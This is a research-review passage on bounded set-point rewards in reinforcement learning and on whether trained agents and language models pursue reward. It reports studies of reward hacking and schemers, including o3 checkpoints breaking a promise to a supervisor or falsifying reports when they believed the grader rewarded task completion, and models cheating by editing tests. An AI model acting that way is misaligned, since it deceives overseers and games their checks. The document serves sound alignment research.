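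Changing the weights in the reward also changed the animals' behaviour as the theory predicts. Yoshida and colleagues trained further animals with deviations in the blue nutrient weighted up to 16 times as heavily as those in the red. The heavier the weight on blue, the further the red nutrient strayed from its set point. Each weighting needed new training, so this shows that the animals learned the relative importance of the two needs during training, not that a trained animal could adjust to a new weighting.

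Yoshida and colleagues then froze the networks and gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. In the mixture richest in red, a ball supplied 0.08 of the red nutrient and 0.02 of the blue. Any sensible compromise between the two nutrients then included some excess red, but the animals ended up with more red than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, even while their red level was too high. Because the networks were frozen and had no memory, they could not adjust during the test to what the balls now contained.

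The published averages may understate this overeating because Yoshida and colleagues counted only the animals that lived to the end of the test, which leaves out any that died from overeating. Metabolism used 1.2 units of each nutrient over the test's 8,000 steps. Replacing that much of the blue nutrient would take 60 balls, which would also supply 4.8 units of the red, far more than the animal could survive.

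An agent also has to observe a level to regulate it, as Yoshida and Man found when they trained agents to share food. In some of their runs, an agent's drive included its partner's hunger at half weight. Agents that could not observe the partner's energy still learned to feed it, but they did so whether its energy was high or low. In a simpler version with two energy levels, agents that could observe the partner's state fed it more often when its energy was low than agents that could not. The reward gave none of these agents a motive for unlimited feeding. Those that overfed the partner did so because they could not observe when it had had enough.

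Even an agent that ends up near its target may depend on continued learning to stay there. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* describes a simulated eater that began in a fasting state, with a set point of 200. It learned that eating was rewarded and kept eating for a while after passing 200, because it still valued eating highly. Repeated penalties then lowered that value until the agent stopped. If its learning had been frozen just after it passed 200, it would probably have kept eating. The agents in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations also kept learning. All 100,000 started 30 units from the set point, and over 1,500 trials their average level returned to it, with no agent ever straying more than 61 units. That is good evidence that the system is stable while it is still learning, but weaker evidence that it would stay stable once learning stopped.

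An agent can settle above its target without having an open-ended motive. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), an agent with a fairly demanding metabolism kept its energy slightly above the set point because a deficit was dangerous. A policy that pursued the set point sensibly would also keep this margin.

### Agents with an adjustable target

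Two studies did move the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues gave their agents the stock, the running total that shows how far an agent is from its target, and asked a single trained network for different totals. Besides the small grid where the agent came within 0.15 of eight targets, they used the video game Pong. A player gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the player. The agent played for 25 seconds at a time, with a different target score in each evaluation. The scores are slightly discounted:

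| Target score | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

When asked for −4, the agent averaged −3.97, which required letting its opponent score. An agent that simply wanted points would not have done this. The agent also stopped close to its other targets except 4, where it fell short even though all the targets were within the training range of −9 to 9. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few games in which the agent scored that well. They had already widened the data by relabelling recorded play as if it had begun with other stocks, and could not reproduce their results without doing so.

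These agents are less informative about whether gradient training passes the boundedness of a reward on to the network, because the researchers programmed the set point and the rule for choosing actions. The network learned only to predict the distribution of future rewards for each action. A formula then scored each prediction by its distance from the target, and the agent took the action with the best expected score. A policy-gradient network has no such formula, so it has to learn the limit in its weights.

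The formula also makes the agent a score maximizer by design, which had a visible effect in another grid. There, the agent had to collect at least a required amount of reward and finish as quickly as possible. Each point of shortfall lowered its score by 50 points in one version and 500 in the other, and collecting too much carried no penalty except the extra time.

| Required amount | Collected, shortfall cost 50 | Collected, shortfall cost 500 |
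|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.62 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

When the required amount was zero, the agent had enough from the start, but it still collected 1.73 on average if shortfalls were heavily penalized. The grid was deterministic, so the extra reward didn't protect the agent against any risk in its environment. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the excess to small errors in the network's predictions, which the heavy penalty magnified. The extra reward was in effect a buffer against the agent's own errors, much as the forager's stores are a buffer against a failure of its food supply. The excess stayed modest because the agent lost a point for each extra step.

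The other study with a movable target comes from medical engineering. *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus nerve stimulation* trained controllers to hold a simulated cardiovascular system at chosen levels. Its PPO controller learned one policy for a wide range of set points. Another method, PILCO, learned one set point at a time and needed about 40 more rounds of training to track a new one. So a network can learn to follow a variable target, but a policy trained for a single target may need retraining for a new one.

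### Tests that are still missing

The studies differ in how much surplus their agents met and in whether anyone moved the target:

| Study | Surplus during training | Finished policy tested in surplus | Set point moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | None | No | No |
| Pihlakas | Possible | Only as part of a total score | No |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mostly at familiar levels | No |
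| Yoshida and Man | Possible | Only through feeding a partner | No |
| Ávila Pires and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at familiar levels | Yes, within the trained range |

None of these researchers trained an agent on a set-point reward only in deficit, froze it, and then started it in surplus. The prediction that such an agent will keep eating is therefore based on the mathematics of the update and on misgeneralization in other tasks. The researchers also didn't test a trained agent on a set point well outside its training range.

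The experiments also gave agents few ways to build up a reserve. Yoshida and Man's agents could carry a portion of food and eat it later, but none of the agents trained on drive reduction in these five studies could store more than that. In most of these environments, a policy with a bounded motive would have behaved the same way as a score maximizer. No one disconnected the reward from the reading to see which one an agent pursued, or examined a trained network for a search process or a representation of the set point.

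The simplest of the missing tests would take little compute, since Yoshida and Man trained each agent in their corridor for only a million steps. An experimenter could start every training episode below the set point and end it as soon as the agent's energy reached that point. The experimenter could then freeze the network and start the agent with its energy halfway to the upper limit and food beside it, to see whether it eats. Repeating the experiment with different shares of surplus episodes in training would show how much experience of surplus an agent needs before it learns to stop eating.

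## Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

In most experiments on set-point rewards, an agent that wanted its needs met would have behaved the same as one that wanted the reward for meeting them. The difference matters because a cap on reward limits what a policy pursues only if the policy pursues reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained policies probably will not pursue reward above all else. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Earning a lot of reward would not make a forager a reward optimizer, but flipping the switch on its gauge for the points while staying hungry would.

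### Turner's argument

In a policy-gradient method, reward only adjusts the network's weights. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the decisions that led to it, such as going to a nearby shop and lifting the slice. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped lead to the bite. Turner accepts that someone who goes out for pizza because it will feel rewarding becomes a little more inclined to pursue reward.

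Turner argues that an agent in early training has no such thoughts. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network has to process the rubbish and the bin, and the updates strengthen whatever steers the robot from the rubbish to the bin. In principle, the robot could learn to tidy up because that leads to reward. In a blue room, it could also learn to tidy up because that leads to seeing a blue wall, though nobody expects it to.

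By the time the robot understands the button, it already has the goal of putting rubbish away. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing until the robot no longer tidied up. That would defeat its current goal, so it doesn't press it. Turner concludes that intelligent agents may value reward somewhat, as many people do, but that reward will not be their main motive.

The first step only describes the algorithm, but the second is less secure. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and later corrected the claim because it is not true of policy gradients in general. An update can also change weights that did not contribute to the action.

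Training also selects for policies that earn high reward. Turner argues that this does not particularly favour policies that aim at reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. This argument shows that selection on a single task gives reward-seeking no special advantage, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely.

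Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that if these proofs applied to people, learning would force them to cross the world for an addictive drug. A real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. In a small grid world, though, an agent can try nearly everything, and Metoyer's agents with a reset action could use it from the first step. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

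The comparison with the blue wall is weakest when training covers many tasks, because every task has a reward, whereas only one room has blue walls. Turner concedes that with a broad enough curriculum, training on mazes and training on sonnets might both reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own skills only in its own setting. Developers now train language models on this kind of mixture of tasks.

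### Language models that already know about reward

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, and some readers took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 essay. In a later restatement, Turner replied that people use "reward hacking" for two things. In reward optimization, an AI system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well, for example by hard-coding the answers that a test expects. Nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

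Turner also cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper, but a model could act for the sake of reward without editing its reward function. A model's statements about reward don't settle whether reward is its goal either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

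Turner has withdrawn one of the original arguments. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training reinforced reward-seeking early on, before the agent had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. A small network like the forager's has no such pretraining, so the withdrawn argument still applies to it.

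For this and two other reasons, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. One is that language models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems crave reward, and may learn to represent themselves that way. The other is that developers can get a language model to prioritize whatever they choose more easily than Turner expected, and they could choose reward.

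Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has specified what would refute this. A system would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of clear choices across varied tasks. It would also have to develop this preference without instructions or demonstrations, and try to influence the signal itself.

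### Agents that plan for reward

Some agents choose actions by their predicted reward. The Go program AlphaGo, which is rewarded for winning, simulates possible continuations and favours the moves it estimates are most likely to win. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay that it concerns policy-gradient methods without a planning model, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Critics replied that this leaves out the most worrying agents, because the most capable agents will plan.

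An agent can plan for predicted reward without wanting the reward signal itself. Suppose a forager plans with a reward model it learned from meals and rests, and the model predicts 20 points for a meal at level 4. Whether the forager flips the switch depends on what the model predicts for a flipped switch. If the forager has never seen one, that prediction depends on how the model generalizes.

Another reply is that even a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that tracks reward. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the better lever. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the same one. A network with a memory that receives its past rewards as inputs and has trained through many swaps can still switch levers after a run of failures when its weights are frozen.

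The best such policy weighs evidence by Bayes' rule. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500, four failures raise them to about 1 to 2 and five to about 2 to 1. The policy therefore switches after the fifth failure, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning of this kind.

This example refutes the claim that policy gradients never produce a policy that pursues reward. But pulling the better lever is the whole task, so the example does not show what the policy would do if it had to choose between the reward and the task. Similarly, with a memory, the set-point forager could work out every reward from successive gauge readings, so tracking its reward is equivalent to tracking its energy as long as the gauge works.

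A third reply is that researchers look for algorithms that earn high reward quickly in many domains, so even if PPO does not produce reward optimizers, their search might eventually find an algorithm that does. Turner's point about selection applies here too, because the researchers are selecting for whatever accompanies a high score. But the more varied their tasks are, the fewer things other than reward accompany a high score on all of them.

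### Reward as evidence of value

People plan and learn from reward, yet most say they would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx offers an explanation in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). In theories of reward, the reward usually has to be simple enough to come from innate signals, such as the taste of food or the pain of an injury, and also has to be what the agent ultimately pursues. De Font-Reaulx argues that in animals and people, the signals and the thing pursued are different. The signals are evidence about "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind estimates and pursues.

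An agent could treat reward as evidence about the things it cares about, much as a person uses light on the retina to judge how far away an object is. The person's judgement is about the object, not the retina. For such an agent, artificially produced reward resembles an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. The agent would have no reason to press a reward button, since that would only mislead it about the things it cares about.

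Such an agent could still use temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate of value using the gap between what the agent expected and what happened. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table and the signal is correct on average, the estimates converge on the right values. They do not if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if it responds to sugar when what matters is healthy eating. The constant bonus for tasty food in Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating could mislead the agent in this way.

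De Font-Reaulx shows how an agent could learn from reward without wanting it, but not that gradient training would produce such an agent. For that to happen, the forager's network would have to represent its energy separately from the gauge reading and the reward, although the three always changed together in training. Basic value also need not be bounded in this account. One of its examples is a man who optimizes for holiness, and he may never have enough of it.

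### Three cases for set-point rewards

If a policy does not represent reward, the shape of the reward function matters only through the behaviour it reinforced, so the cap is irrelevant once training ends. Whether the policy keeps eating in surplus then depends on whether training penalized this and whether the network learned from that to stop.

If a policy's goal is this reward, the cap limits what it can gain, and a forager that starts at level 4 can gain at most 36 points. But the forager can get all 36 at once by flipping the switch. Someone might repair the gauge, so the forager also gains by guarding the switch, for the same reason that the score maximizer gained by storing food.

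The cap also applies to each episode separately. Every new episode that starts at level 4 offers another 36 points, so a forager that cared about reward in later episodes could earn 360 points from ten such episodes. If the reward were −D at every step, it would instead lose at least 20 points in each one, unless it used the switch. Training counts only rewards from the current episode, so it does not favour caring about later rewards, but it may not prevent that either.

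Only the formula caps the reward, so a forager that could write directly to the memory where the reward is stored could enter a million. Whether it would want to depends on whether it values being close to the target or having a large number stored. The rewards in training could not distinguish these two goals, because the formula always produced the number.

Finally, a policy might want the approval of graders in general. A grader is whatever process scores a model's outputs, such as a set of tests or another model. A language model with this motive might train on a thousand kinds of task, only one of which has a set-point reward. On that task, the model would learn that stopping at the target scores highest, and it would stop there. If it later came to believe that doing more would score higher, it would do more. The cap on that one reward also would not limit how much approval the model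 sought on other tasks.

A model might also pursue approval as a means, for example to avoid modification until it could pursue something else. The cap would then not limit its real goal. The experiments on small agents do not show which of these cases applies to language models, but researchers have begun to measure whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

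When the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as though a false claim were true, such as that the grader rewards for-loops. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it. Stating the claim in the prompt would not work well, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

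A single false belief would be ambiguous. A model that learned that the grader liked list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, might infer that users liked them too. In a trial run, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started writing them. The researchers therefore put two authorities in conflict. They trained one copy of each model to believe that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted for-loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used comprehensions is the grader gap:

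grader gap = rate(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is the feature, in this case comprehensions. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. To combine features with different starting rates, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, since a rate already at 95% has little room to rise.

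The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it was trained to please. The grader-trained version favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points. On three other kinds of coding task, the user-trained version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. The method can therefore detect a change in whom a model tries to please, but a gap near zero is harder to interpret.

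They then tested four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tests used three coding-style choices, in which the models had no reason of their own to prefer either option, and four authorities, with an invented European law as a control. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three other authorities. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the late model was not simply more responsive to anything it had read. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

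### Honesty that depends on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

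| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

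The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as in the 87% condition, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. It kept its promise after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task completed. Its honesty in that condition was real, but it depended on a belief about the grader that could change.

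The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. As they explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit without thinking about its grader. These two had apparently learned something broader, because their preference for the grader extended to coding style:

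| Model | Mean grader gap before learning to cheat | Mean grader gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which mildly supports the measure.

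The results are closest to the third case, in which a policy wants graders' approval in general. The o3 checkpoints responded to a grader's supposed preference about quotation marks, which they had no other reason to care about. The study does not show that they wanted approval for its own sake, since the researchers' definition of reward-seeking also covers approval as a means to something else. The study also does not refute Turner, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task is giving up honesty to do the task, and it does not interfere with the signal.

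One transcript comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers say they hand-picked this example, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

None of these tests involved a set-point reward. To test one with the same method, researchers could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards stopping at a target or going past it, with users wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards in each case. If the copies stopped at different points, the model's restraint would depend on what it believed the grader rewarded, as the late checkpoint's honesty did.

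### The attempt with Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from a single training run at one company. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker. Reinforcement learning runs vary in length, in their mixture of tasks and in how easily a model can cheat, and the o3 run may have encouraged attention to graders in ways that Olmo's did not. Olmo's earlier training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers may also have mattered. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the version of the study on the forum LessWrong, suggested that good safety training might have made the o3 checkpoints favour the leadership over the grader. The reader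 also noted, however, that gpt-oss-120b leans towards the grader despite its safety training.

The measurement may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. In their own experiments, models that could state a planted belief when asked did not always recall it during a coding task. The documents may suit some models better than others, since an OpenAI grader is a more natural authority for an OpenAI model. The type of fine-tuning is a less likely explanation. The researchers retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, but they trained the open models with small add-on modules called adapters, as vigji did for Olmo. One of those open models, gpt-oss-120b, still showed large gaps.

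Reinforcement learning did change how Olmo responds to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The version with more training mentioned that it might be under evaluation roughly twice as often. This is compatible with vigji's result, since a model can notice a test without caring what the grader wants, but vigji's experiment seems worth repeating on the version with more training.

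Together, the two studies show that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader, but they do not show that it usually does. Predicting when it will requires knowing which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to identify those pressures.

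## Which dispositions reinforcement learning favours

If training never takes the forager past its set point, a policy that stops eating there and one that always eats earn the same reward. Which one the forager learns then depends on the network's initial tendencies, how fast each disposition improves with practice, and how useful each one is in other situations.

### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, offers a general way to think about this competition. It treats a network's decisions as the combined effect of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions in certain contexts. One of the forager's patterns might be to eat when the gauge reads low and food is within reach. A pattern has more influence the more the network's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning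 strengthens patterns that lead to highly rewarded actions.

Some patterns are motivations, which favour any action that the network expects to lead to a particular result. In the essay, "motivation" is only a summary of behaviour and does not imply that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

Training can strengthen a motivation whose goal has no effect on reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where its developers record its reward. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number, the agent passes tests, and training strengthens the motivation. If the agent edits the log instead, its real reward stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. Training can strengthen a desire for as many meals as possible in the same way while the forager is below its set point.

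According to the essay, three families of motivation can earn the highest possible reward:

- Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power, and score well in training for that purpose.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits that together earn as much reward as the other two.

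A forager that eats when its gauge reads low and rests when it reads high is driven by a simple kludge. The motive the developer intended is often not among the dispositions that training favours, because most reward functions have flaws and an agent that exploits them scores higher. An accurate set-point reward reduces this problem, because a forager with a bounded motive gets as much reward as any other, except where stockpiling food would reduce its risks.

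According to the essay, when patterns are equally fit, "implicit priors" determine which one training favours. The term covers everything besides fitness that makes a pattern more or less likely. The essay compares this process to Bayesian inference, where the final odds depend on both the prior and the evidence. Fitness serves as the evidence, and training rarely supplies enough of it to overwhelm the prior. For example, many current language models probably never learn some forms of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them during training.

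A forum curator objected that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* omits reflection. A capable system might examine and revise its own motives, and those revisions could matter more than which motives training selected. Another commenter asked how the model applies to systems that keep learning after deployment, where selection has no clear end. Both points matter for advanced language models, but not much for a small forager with frozen weights.

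### How a trait spreads

Biologists have an exact equation for how selection changes the average of a trait, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. Their population consists of all the pairs of prompts and responses that a model might produce. Each pair has a trait score s, and an update multiplies its probability by a weight ω. The change in the average trait is

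ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the update tends to raise the probability of responses that have the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of the same response, which may occur if researchers measure the trait inside the network. Transmission is zero for a trait that is visible in the response itself.

For example, suppose a language model plays the forager and sometimes writes in its reasoning that more food is always better. The model eats in half of its attempts and rests in the other half. The thought appears in 80% of the eating attempts and 20% of the resting attempts. An update then makes every eating attempt 10% more likely and every resting attempt 10% less likely. The thought now appears in 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 53%, of attempts, up from 50%, although nothing in the reward refers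 to it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

The researchers first checked the equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait became more common when it went with high quality and rarer when it went with low quality. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. The suggestion was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned reward. The trait was the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion. Over 100 updates, the changes calculated from the equation closely matched the measured changes.

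This match shows that the equation correctly accounts for a change in a real model after an update. The equation cannot predict the change in advance, because the weight ω compares a response's probability before and after the update.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It too describes mathematically why some traits become more common, but it aims to measure each of the training pressures responsible. Arguments about which traits will spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that could settle them. If developers knew which pressure made a harmful trait more common, they could change that pressure instead of training against the trait itself. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning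 pipelines. Among other things, it predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A forecast needs quantities that developers can measure before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one for language models trained with GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the responses and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch raises its log-weight by

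Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour thus gains from being common as well as from being better. With the constant fitted on one run, the formula predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The predictions used only the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Since two behaviours with equal advantages differ only in π, the formula implies that the more common one gains faster.

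### Starting points

The research group Geodesic has studied this effect in a toy model. The policy chooses among a few actions with a softmax, which converts preferences into probabilities. Each update changes the preference for an action in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less, the two successful actions have equal advantages, so the more likely one gets the larger update. Geodesic proves that under smooth, noise-free training, the probability of that action keeps rising relative to that of the other successful action.

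Real training works from samples, so chance affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the two successful actions equally likely ended with very different policies, depending on which action the policy sampled early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences. Two foragers with the same reward and initial weights could therefore acquire different dispositions.

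An initial lead can even help a worse action for a while. In another of the simulations, honest work on a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1 and failure earns nothing. Suppose the policy starts by working honestly 15% of the time, cheating 5% and failing 80%. The average reward is 0.17, so honest work gets an update of 0.15 × 0.63, about 0.095, while cheating gets 0.05 × 0.83, about 0.042, and honest work extends its lead. But once failures have disappeared and the policy works honestly 95% of the time, the average is 0.81. Honest work is then slightly worse than average, and cheating gains. In this model, enough training always ends with the action that earns most, so honest work's early lead only delays cheating. If two actions earn the same reward, training does not correct an early lead in this way.

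The same mathematics applies to motives. Geodesic considers a policy that draws on three ways of thinking, one ineffective, one aligned with the developer's wishes and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned ways produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures looked the same throughout training, but only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking behaved well in new situations. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not proof that large language models behave this way. It cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that produced similar learning in language models, though those researchers had first deliberately built the mixture of behaviours into the models.

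### "Stop at the target" against "get more"

An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for the forager's set point. Suppose that at the start of each one-step episode the forager acts on one of three patterns: always rest (90% of episodes), get as much as possible (6%), or stop at the target (4%). Every episode starts at level 4, where eating earns 20 points and resting loses 13.

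"Get more" and "stop at the target" both eat at level 4, so they have the same advantage, 29.7 points at the start. Each preference grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is initially 0.06 × 29.7, or 1.78, for "get more" and 0.04 × 29.7, or 1.19, for "stop at the target". With a step size of 0.01, the resting pattern takes about 210 updates to fall to 1% of episodes. By then the odds of "get more" against "stop at the target" have risen from 1.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1, although the reward never favoured either.

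Now suppose a share q of the episodes starts at level 14, where eating loses 20 points and resting gains 7. "Stop at the target" then earns 27 points more in those episodes and the same in all the others, so its average lead is 27q. If the forager has stopped using the resting pattern altogether, the time it takes to bring the odds back from 12 to 1 to even is inversely proportional to that lead:

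| Share of episodes in surplus | Average lead of "stop at the target" | Updates until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.1% | 0.027 | About 31,000 |
| 1% | 0.27 | About 3,100 |
| 10% | 2.7 | About 310 |
| 50% | 13.5 | About 60 |

When 1% of episodes are in surplus, undoing the accidental lead takes about 15 times as long as creating it. Any remaining use of the resting pattern would delay the correction further, because deficit episodes would still widen the lead. Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring features of their early goals, which shows that such a lead can persist through later training.

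If the forager in the illustration had instead started with 6% "stop at the target" and 4% "get more", training in deficit alone would have favoured stopping by 12 to 1. A developer could therefore try to make restraint the more common pattern before reinforcement learning begins, for instance by training a language model on examples of agents that stop when they have enough.

Reinforcement learning may fail to strengthen a pattern that is too rare to succeed often. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether agents learn to switch to a different action after their own failures, despite a prior tendency to persist. Below a threshold, GRPO strengthened the tendency to persist. Above it, the agents discovered switching, used it under other rules and became decisive. When agents did not learn to switch, more training or repeated problems could help, as could continuing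 the same run instead of starting again. The researchers fitted a formula to 13 training recipes, but it failed on recipes outside that range, so the threshold probably varies.

The illustration also gives the forager a single tendency to use each pattern, however hungry it is. A real network might use "get more" when it is hungry and "stop at the target" when it is full. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning in language models, supports this possibility. It found that training could match different strategies from pretraining to different problems, as well as favour one strategy overall. A forager that chose between the patterns according to its gauge would need far fewer surplus episodes to learn to rest in surplus. But it would still act on "get more" when hungry, and it might choose the wrong pattern in an unfamiliar kind of surplus, such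 as a full larder.

### More varied training

So far the two patterns have competed in one environment. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that turns the behavioural selection model into equations, covers the case of many environments. Its main example is reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on it, but according to the post the equations fit other patterns too.

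In each environment, the model reasons about reward with probability p. When it does, it earns s on average, the reward-seeking skill. When it doesn't, it earns l, the local skill, which comes from rules of thumb for that environment. Its average reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

Each of p, s and l is a logistic function of an underlying number, which we can call z, x and y respectively. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes these numbers at the following rates:

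- for p: α_z · p(1 − p) · (s − l)
- for s: α_x · p · s(1 − s)
- for l: α_y · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The factors α, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity improves. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than the local rules do. Each skill improves faster the more the model uses it, and a rare pattern gets little practice.

Suppose a model reasons about reward 1% of the time (p = 0.01), its reward-seeking skill is 0.6, its local skill (l) is 0.3, and all the learnabilities are 1. The rate for p is then about 0.003, while the rate for l is about 0.21, or 70 times as high. The local skill reaches 0.6 before p has risen noticeably above 1%, and reward-seeking then has no advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake it.

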